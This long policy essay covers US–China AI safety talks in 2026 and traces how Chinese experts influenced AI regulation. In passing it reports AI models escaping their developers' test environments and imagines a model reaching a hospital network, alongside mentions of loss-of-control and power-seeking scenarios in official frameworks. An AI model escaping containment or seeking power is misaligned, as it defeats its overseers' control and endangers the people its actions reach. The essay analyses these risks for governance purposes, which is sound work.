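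The presidents met again in Washington in late September. Both governments then announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and an AI dialogue in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). Their accounts of the terminology differed. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

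One-sided accounts of the third meeting between Trump and Xi, in Shenzhen on 19 November, warrant caution. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on managing AI safety. But that day Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

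Bessent gave the most specific account a day later, saying the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The reports are compatible if the "minimum guardrails" concern military use, since a promise between two armed forces is not a global rule for companies. Until either government publishes a text, it is safest to assume that the two countries have only a dialogue, an incident channel and, according to Bessent, an understanding about military decisions. None of these requires either country to regulate its AI developers.

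### The cautiously hopeful experts

Some Chinese foreign policy experts were asking for talks with the United States before Mythos appeared in April. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of CASS called for reviving the official dialogue, and in Munich in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) records both, along with several essays published around the Beijing summit.

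Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers a sweeping agreement between China and the United States "unrealistic". She wants narrow work on shared risks, such as technical exchanges about testing, joint or parallel exercises, common terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents. She worries that a government could mistake another country's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack.

One case already shows how such a mistake might begin. In September, CNN reported that American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship because an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly said it was carrying nuclear material. An officer checked the report just in time, according to CCTV's World Weekly programme. A channel between governments would help in such a case even if neither trusted the other, because both would want to avoid an accidental fight.

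Sun Chenghao, Xiao's colleague, wants to build on the nuclear agreement by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and working out practical limits on AI in nuclear command systems, since he thinks a complete ban is unrealistic. He also wants China and the United States to assess civilian risks that cross borders, including loss of control over AI agents.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that each country may become less secure as it tries to protect itself through a technological lead. She supports exchanges on incident reports, model evaluation and red teaming, provided they go both ways. She thinks China would not accept compliance rules that the United States wrote alone. She also warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.

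Under most of these proposals, governments would share information and companies would take on no new duties. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Those talks would then cover the main gap in China's domestic rules.

The choice of topic also affects which Chinese experts gain from the talks. After visiting the World AI Conference in July, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) judged in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to win much support from Chinese authorities. They expected more support for proposals to stop people misusing AI for hacking or for biological and chemical weapons. Their view on loss of control soon looked too pessimistic, because within two months the CAC was warning publicly about extreme cases of it. By 21 September, according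 to Sing Tao Daily, the two governments planned to discuss risks including runaway agents.

Preventing AI misuse may be a less obvious shared interest for China and the United States than Americans assume. In the ChinaTalk conversation, Sheehan suggested that Beijing worries less than Washington about attacks by foreign terrorists. Gewirtz disagreed, saying the Party plans obsessively for the worst. He attributed its relative lack of concern to assumptions about what AI could do, which new models might change.

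ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* surveyed experts on the prospects for US–China talks. Specialists in relations between the two countries gave only two topics a better-than-even chance of productive official dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. Experts with experience of unofficial talks were more hopeful about almost every topic.

### Safety as a way to hold China back

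Suspicion of American motives is common even among people who welcome the talks. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis of the May summit by three researchers at Fudan University, supports dialogue and practical cooperation. It also notes that Bessent said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that he wanted to build American values into AI practice and "roll those out to the world". The researchers thought this suggested that Washington hoped to write the rules for everyone. They called chips the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue.

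Export controls played a similar role in the debate in 2024. Geopolitechs observed that year that American participants cared most about existential risk and the spread of dangerous technology, while most Chinese experts cared more about China's right to develop AI. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), published by the state-run Global Times, cited experts who said American "hegemony" was undermining cooperation.

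Several people Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai argued that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power, because developers who are short of chips are more likely to cut corners on testing. They have a point, since testing a large model thoroughly uses many of the same chips as training and serving it. But a developer with more chips could also use all of them to build a stronger model.

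A "chips for safety" deal, which the Carnegie Endowment discusses, is meant to solve this by easing American controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Such a deal would be hard to make fair, because China could keep the chips after abandoning its commitments, and the United States could stop further sales after China had changed its rules.

American hawks make it easier to defend the suspicion that AI safety is an excuse for containment. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith and recommends narrow talks with "maximum pressure" through export controls. He presents the pressure as a way to secure long-term AI safety, which is unlikely to reassure Chinese readers who already hold this suspicion.

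State media have mostly supported dialogue while objecting to the restrictions. A *People's Daily* commentary on 1 June welcomed cooperation but attached conditions, according to Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026). In October, a China Economic Net commentary praised the new dialogue and incident channel but warned that technology barriers would raise the cost of innovation and leave less room to cooperate. Chinese experts can therefore support talks in public, but saying that the chip controls had a genuine safety purpose would be much riskier.

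### Answers to the American calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for pacing the development of frontier AI so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Trump disagreed, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026).

Chinese state media attacked the calls for a slowdown as a tactic for containing China. This was wrong about US policy, because the president had rejected the idea. A slowdown by American companies alone would also help Chinese companies catch up. The containment objection is stronger against a slowdown that binds both countries, which could preserve whatever lead the United States had when it began.

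Anthropic was also poorly placed to persuade a Chinese audience. On 14 May, during the Beijing summit, it had published a report warning that Chinese laboratories could use gaps in export controls to come within months of American models. The Fudan researchers summarised the report as a call for measures to slow China's AI development. When Anthropic asked the whole industry to slow down four months later, Chinese readers could reasonably wonder whether the request was aimed at China.

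Some Chinese scholars accept part of the case anyway. Zheng Youde wanted tighter controls but not a general pause, while Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhou Hui want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. None of them was answering Amodei, and Yao, Xue and Zhou took their positions well before his appeal, so it is hard to dismiss their views as borrowed from the United States.

Their proposals, though, are for emergencies and would not slow the whole industry. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects warnings from Yao, Xue and Zeng Yi, including Yao's call for attention to "existential risks". MIRI, an American research institute that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, finds these warnings encouraging. But scientists who fear a disaster may still not want China to slow down, especially if the United States might carry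 on.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has responded to American leadership with a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July, the day before Xi opened the World AI Conference. According to Graylin and colleagues, the members reportedly include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Serbia, but no major Western democracy.

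The early programme is mostly meant to help poorer countries use AI. Xi offered 5,000 training places over five years to people from developing countries, along with cooperation centres for Southeast Asia and Africa. These offers appeal to governments that lack engineers and computers, and they have little to do with testing frontier models.

The organization is independent of the United Nations, although its agreement invokes the principles of the UN Charter and the UN secretary-general attended the signing. The UN held its own first AI governance meeting for all member states in Geneva ten days earlier. Graylin and colleagues think China intends the new body to compete with the UN process, but they also think the body's programme would fit well with a proposed UN fund for AI skills, data and computing.

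Beijing prefers the UN to smaller groups partly because developing countries are in the majority there and many of them want what China offers. Washington also cannot choose the UN's members. When the United States and nine other countries signed an AI declaration in November, the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive small circles", Yicai reported. Cai Cuihong similarly argues that AI governance must include the Global South. Americans can answer that an organization without any major Western democracy also looks exclusive. Tsinghua CISS notes that some in Washington see the organization as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains.

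Within China, the organization helps people who want to keep sharing models more than it helps scientists who want action on catastrophic risk. In more than 1,500 submissions to the UN meeting, most non-governmental groups ranked safety first, but governments prioritized building their own AI capacity. Chinese scientists worried about loss of control may therefore find that officials take more interest in the problem in talks with the United States than in talks with countries friendly to China.

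### Does fear of falling behind delay strict rules?

Gewirtz compares AI with China's internet industry. Officials at first asked internet companies for little more than censorship, and only later cracked down on the industry's financial and social risks. He says AI companies have not faced a similar crackdown, partly because AI is "such an area of national competition", but he expects one eventually.

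The Chinese reaction to Mythos fits his argument. Officials asked for access to the model but did not get it, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026). One contributor found both worry about China's cyber defences and new urgency about building comparable offensive tools. It would be hard to persuade officials to accept a rule that delayed a Chinese equivalent if they felt exposed without one.

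But rivalry has not stopped China from regulating AI in general. Companies must pass content checks, label what their models produce, and follow rules on human-like AI that regulators finalized in April 2026. Rivalry has even led to some restrictions, and Beijing will evidently hold its own companies back when it sees a strategic reason. Gewirtz points out that Chinese regulators prevent laboratories from buying the Nvidia chips they want because Beijing fears depending on an American supplier. The October export notice also adds work for developers.

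The claim is convincing only in a narrower form. Rivalry probably makes officials reluctant to delay the best models for safety, but not to regulate speech, chips and exports. Sheehan adds that Chinese laboratories already have so many compliance duties that they do much less voluntary testing for frontier risks than American ones. If he is right, some of the shortfall in testing comes from how China regulates, and easing the rivalry would not fix that part.

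The history of the comprehensive AI law offers mixed evidence for the theory that rivalry discourages regulation. The State Council weakened its promise of a law in 2025, which fits the theory. But it strengthened the promise on 11 May 2026, two days before Trump's visit began, when competition over AI was no less intense.

### Do talks speed the rules up?

The opposite, practical argument is that officials who discuss AI testing with another government need tests they can describe, an agency that can answer questions, and people who understand the results.

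Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). American officials can now describe the nominally voluntary pre-release review that the Trump administration has set up for frontier models. China's compulsory assessment mostly checks content, so Chinese negotiators would have to rely on voluntary work by organisations such as CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab, or ask for better official tests.

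Foreign contacts have already influenced how China organises its safety research, since the Carnegie Endowment calls the China AI Safety and Development Association the country's "self-described counterpart" to foreign institutes. But the association was founded after official AI talks with Washington had stopped, so the wider diplomacy around AI summits explains the association better than the bilateral dialogue does.

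The timing of China's recent AI safety documents gives some, but not much, reason to think that the talks with the United States influenced them. The CAC's warning about loss of control and version 3.0 of TC260's framework both came out in the weeks before the Washington summit, and AI Safety in China connected them with the talks in its headlines. However, TC260 had also published versions of its framework in September of 2024 and 2025, when no talks were under way. The summer's AI escapes are enough to explain the warning, and TC260 had formed its AI safety working group in March, two months before the presidents agreed to a dialogue. The coming summit may have affected how officials worded these texts, but China was clearly able to do the work without it.

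The incident channel could have a more direct effect. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood the channel was operating by early October. Six weeks later, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

If an unreleased Chinese model escaped from its developer's test environment and reached an American hospital's network, officials in Beijing could not warn Washington promptly unless the company told them. Neither the 2023 Measures nor TC260's incident guide would require the company to do so. If the Chinese government had promised prompt warnings, it would have a good reason to make such reports compulsory.

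China and the United States would not need identical laws to coordinate on AI incidents. Graylin and colleagues report that participants in one session at the Shanghai conference proposed a common way to classify incidents, a standard report form, and agreed thresholds for deciding which cases are urgent. Their model was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet navies used to avoid dangerous encounters while remaining enemies.

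Exchanging test methods is riskier because, as Sheehan warns, learning how to test a model for a dangerous ability may also help a developer build it. He still favours sharing fairly general information, because Chinese models will pose risks to everyone and better Chinese testing would help catch those risks.

Talks could also slow domestic rules. If Chinese officials believed that Washington would trade access to chips for safety commitments, they would have a reason to delay a testing requirement they might otherwise adopt, because a rule already in force is worth less in a negotiation.

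## How much have experts changed the rules?

Chinese regulators consult experts widely, and some of what the experts asked for has later appeared in the rules. That alone is weak evidence that the experts influenced the rules. A professor who recommends labels on AI-generated video a year before the government requires them may have persuaded an official, or may just have guessed what officials were about to do.

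### What would count as influence

The case for an expert's influence is strong when three things are true:

- A distinctive idea appears in the expert's work before it appears in an official text.
- The expert had a known channel to the people who drafted the rule.
- The idea then appears in the rule, and no other source for it is more likely.

The idea has to be distinctive because nearly everyone in the debate wants AI to be safe and controllable. An unusual term or legal device is much better evidence of an expert's influence than a stock phrase.

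When a rule change matches an expert's advice, other possible sources for it are usually easy to find. Officials may consult experts who already agree with them, in which case the advice only confirms a decision. The expert and the official may both have copied a foreign rule. Companies with more money at stake may also have asked for the same change.

It is hard to tell whether experts' proposals led to the algorithm registry, which the CAC created in its 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms. The earliest public call for one that Sheehan found came from the legal academic Liu Deliang in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment advertised on the search engine Baidu. But when the CAC consulted experts on the rules, one pointed to New York City's new directory of the algorithms its agencies use. The Chinese state had also long registered things such as books and the colour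 of each car, and the CAC had set up a registry for blockchains in 2019. Liu's proposal is closer to the CAC's registry than New York's directory is, because Liu wanted to register companies' algorithms. Even so, officials could have thought of a registry without either.

The term "deep synthesis", the CAC's name for AI-generated media in its 2022 rules, has a clearer origin. Tencent's research institute proposed it in a May 2020 report as a neutral alternative to "deepfakes", and Sheehan found no earlier use in Chinese state media. The CAC, which put the term in the title of its draft rules in January 2022, very probably got it from Tencent, although Sheehan could not establish whether the company lobbied for it. The report may also have made the rules broader than Tencent wanted, because it discussed many harmless kinds of AI-generated media and the rules then covered those too.

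The best testimony concerns the clause protecting delivery riders. Advisers who helped draft the 2021 rules told Sheehan that the clause came from the outcry over the 2020 exposé based on sociologists' research. The State Council had called on delivery platforms to improve their algorithms a month before the CAC published its draft, so without the interviews an outsider might have credited the State Council alone.

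### The generative AI rules of 2023

The CAC's text changed so much between the draft of April 2023 and the final Measures of July that it is the obvious place to look for expert influence. *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, by Kawashima of Kobe University (2025), describes a sharp turn from control towards innovation. The table compares the draft, as translated into English by Huang, Toner and colleagues in *Translation* (2023), with the final text from AGORA. Article numbers are in brackets.

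| Subject | April draft | July final text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true and accurate (7) | Providers must take "effective measures" to make it more so (7) |
| Security assessment | Every service offered to the public (6) | Only services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people (17) |
| Unlawful output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat (15) | Stop it, correct it and report it, with no deadline for retraining (14) |
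| Profiling of users | Banned (11) | No ban (11) |
| Fines of the Measures' own | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases (20) | None (21) |

Several of these changes match earlier criticism of the draft. China Policy's *juggling inhibition and incentive in AI*, a digest of the debate written before the final text, quotes Zhang Ping of Peking University, who thought it impractical to expect developers to verify the accuracy of training data. Wang Ran of Tianjin University saw no reason to ban profiling when most online services do it. Zan Lingxiao, from a district prosecutor's office, objected that the draft put duties on providers and none on users; Article 4 of the final text applies to both.

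The closest match between a proposal and the final rules concerns the security assessment. According to Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, seven Chinese scholars proposed limiting it to services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, and Article 17 does that. But the draft had already told companies to follow an existing regulation on security assessments, and that regulation's title contained the same limit, so the CAC may just have gone back to its own earlier rule. Sun and Zeng also do not name the seven scholars, so readers cannot check from their account whether any of them had access to the drafters.

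Companies wanted most of these changes too. In a second article, *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng conclude that several changes "appear attributable" to feedback from industry and legal experts, and they name Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, among others. In *平衡与发展* (2023), lawyers at the firm Han Kun also credit public feedback for changes, including the exemption of research and internal use. But Sun and Zeng had read the draft as covering only services for the public, so that exemption may just have spelled out what the drafters already meant.

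The timetable also allows other explanations. The comment period closed on 10 May and the CAC approved the text internally on 23 May, so officials either worked very fast or had heard the main objections before the deadline. They may also have decided to relax the rules for their own reasons. The agencies that joined the CAC in issuing the final version may have asked for changes, since the text gained new articles on promoting AI. The leadership was also becoming more supportive of technology companies. In the week the Measures were released, Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, reported that the country's second-ranking leader had publicly encouraged these companies.

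Advice that companies would not have welcomed can help separate scholars' influence from that of companies. Fang Binxing, known as the father of China's Great Firewall, feared that generative AI could manipulate its users and so threaten the state. Zeng Yi wanted to moderate AI's development because the technology was advancing faster than the state could manage. The July text instead loosened the rules. The experts who got what they wanted in 2023 were mostly those who agreed with industry. They may still have mattered, since an official can more easily accept a company's request when independent professors support it.

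The critics got the CAC to soften its text, but the agency got much of the control back through the filing procedure. Sheehan reports that regulators began to withhold acceptance of algorithm filings until they were satisfied that a model was safe, which made a filing more like a licence. In October 2023 a standards body published a draft list of tests that a model would have to pass before its filing was accepted.

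### AI companions

In December 2025 the CAC proposed rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with people, such as companion apps. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July.

The final rules are easier on companies in several ways, according to Concordia AI. The draft required a person to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user was contemplating suicide. Article 13 of the final version instead requires the company to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. This spares a company whose app has millions of users the cost of keeping staff ready to step into any conversation. Article 2 also excludes everyday tools such as tutoring bots and productivity assistants.

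Protection for children became stricter. Article 14 bans companies from offering minors virtual partners, family members or other intimate relationships. It also requires a parent's consent for users under 14 and replaces the draft's single "minor mode" with several for different ages. Article 8 adds a ban on content that may lead minors to imitate unsafe behaviour or develop bad habits.

There is little evidence that experts caused any of these changes. In a January 2026 commentary on the draft, two other Han Kun lawyers, Jia Weiheng and Long Jiwei, suggested that the phrase "emotional interaction", which determined whom the rules would cover, might need clarifying. The final text refers to "continuous emotional interaction" and lists exclusions. This change followed their commentary, but any company lawyer would have noticed the same problem, and there is no known link between the two lawyers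 and the drafters. Concordia AI correctly predicted that the CAC would remove duties that companies could not carry out at scale. This suggests that Concordia AI understands the regulator, but it is not evidence that Concordia AI influenced the rule.

Industry pressure would explain the lighter duties but not the ban on virtual partners for minors, which loses companies customers. Public alarm is a likelier cause of the ban, since Jia and Long cite media reports that extreme incidents involving such services had made regulation more urgent. The consent rule also has an older source in the Personal Information Protection Law, which already requires a parent's consent before a company handles the data of a child under 14.

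In both the companion rules and the generative AI rules, the CAC replaced a duty to achieve a result in the draft with a duty to make an effort in the final text. Perhaps it publishes strict drafts expecting to relax them. If so, comparing the drafts with the final texts exaggerates what critics achieved, although they may still affect which clauses the CAC relaxes.

### Loss of control

Experts certainly helped write the official text on loss of control. Sheehan and Singer point out that the acknowledgements in version 2.0 of TC260's framework include leading laboratories and universities. It is harder to say where the idea came from and whether the officials guiding the work already wanted it.

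The general demand for control came from Xi Jinping, who said in 2018 that China must make AI "controllable", according to Sheehan. The science ministry's expert committee put a similar phrase in its principles the following year. The committee's better-known norm of 2021, that people should keep control of AI, is therefore weak evidence that officials were following experts. The CASS group's Model Law of August 2023 was more specific, with clauses on human oversight and intervention, but these could also have developed from Xi's instruction.

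The 2024 framework's scenario of a power-seeking AI is much more distinctive and closely resembles earlier warnings from scientists abroad. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan's *Science* paper on such risks had come out earlier that year, and Xue had led the science ministry's committee. They or their colleagues could have brought the idea into Chinese policy. Its foreign origin does not count against expert influence here, because someone still had to persuade the drafters to include it in a Chinese document. No published account identifies who did.

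The scenario appeared in 2024, two years before the best-known escapes from test environments, so those incidents cannot have prompted it. They do explain much of version 3.0, which cites them. Expert influence is therefore most plausible in 2024, when officials had no incident to react to.

Safety specialists now have better access to standard-setting. Concordia AI has joined TC260's working group on AI safety, and TC260's 2026 report on agents includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Most of the report concerns more immediate problems, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. Six of the standards it proposes are priorities for the next year or two, but no binding rule yet requires companies to test their models for loss of control.

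### The draft laws

China has not enacted a counterpart to any of the scholars' draft AI laws, so there is no official text to compare them with. Its data protection law is a discouraging precedent. Zhou Hanhua of CASS later recalled that a government office asked a team of scholars to work on such a law, and that they produced a draft in 2005. The effort then stalled for years. By the time officials returned to it, technology and law had changed so much that little of the draft is visible in the 2021 law, according to Graham Webster's introduction to DigiChina's forum.

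Those scholars had a direct request from the government, which is about as much access as an expert can get, but it was not enough. Webster notes that other scholars' drafts have fed directly into official bills. Timing may matter more than access, because a draft is most useful when officials are ready to write a bill. The CASS group has published three versions of its Model Law in 19 months, which should at least keep it from becoming outdated as the 2005 draft did.

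Opponents of a general law have not clearly won either. Concordia AI reports that two state media articles in April 2026 called conditions for a unified AI law "not ripe" and a systematic law "not advisable", because it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. The State Council still strengthened its promise of comprehensive legislation in May. No bill had followed by November, as opponents wanted, but bargaining between ministries over its contents could also explain the delay.

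### Do scholars matter?

Geopolitechs wrote in September 2025 that many academic discussions of AI governance "seem to have limited influence on actual policymaking". Sheehan had concluded two years earlier that provisions in China's AI rules "can often be traced back" to think tanks or academics.

Sheehan and Geopolitechs were describing different periods. Sheehan studied rules from 2021 to 2023, when the CAC was new to the subject and needed help. Geopolitechs was writing during a lull in binding rules, when everyone had fewer chances to influence one. The lull ended three months later with the companion draft. Geopolitechs was also judging academics and prominent commentators, whereas Sheehan's account includes journalists, company researchers and the engineers at CAICT.

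Sheehan's evidence is better because he interviewed advisers and traced particular terms and clauses, while Geopolitechs offered an impression without examples. But he works backwards from finished rules, so his method is biased and can easily miss ideas that never made it into them.

Both could be right. If 100 experts each made three suggestions on one regulation, the drafters would have 300 suggestions. The final generative AI Measures have only 24 articles. Even if an expert had inspired every article, most of the suggestions would have gone unused, and most of the experts could reasonably feel ignored.

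According to Sheehan, the Party's worries about online content led to both of the rules he traced. He says people outside the government then added other concerns and changed some of the terms, but he does not claim that scholars set the agenda.

Expert advice seems to have influenced binding rules most when it concerned what companies could feasibly do. The CAC rewrote clauses in 2023 that critics had called unworkable, and it made similar changes to the companion rules. This is fairly good evidence that critics as a group had an effect, but poor evidence that scholars in particular did, because companies wanted the same changes. The sociologists who studied delivery riders have a better claim to independent influence, because the clause they helped to inspire put new duties on the platforms.

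Official documents that experts helped draft now include warnings about frontier AI, but most of these documents are not binding. Complete draft laws have made the least progress so far.

Zeng Yi may be a partial exception among those asking for more restraint. In 2023 he said AI companies should set up specialised ethics and safety committees. Measures issued in April 2026 require companies, universities and research institutes to have AI ethics committees, and the final text dropped the draft's qualifier "where conditions permit". However, the Party and the State Council had already called for internal ethics mechanisms in March 2022, building on a 2021 science ministry draft. Zeng's 2023 remarks came too late to be the source of that earlier text, but he could have influenced it, since he sat on the ministry's expert committee at the time.
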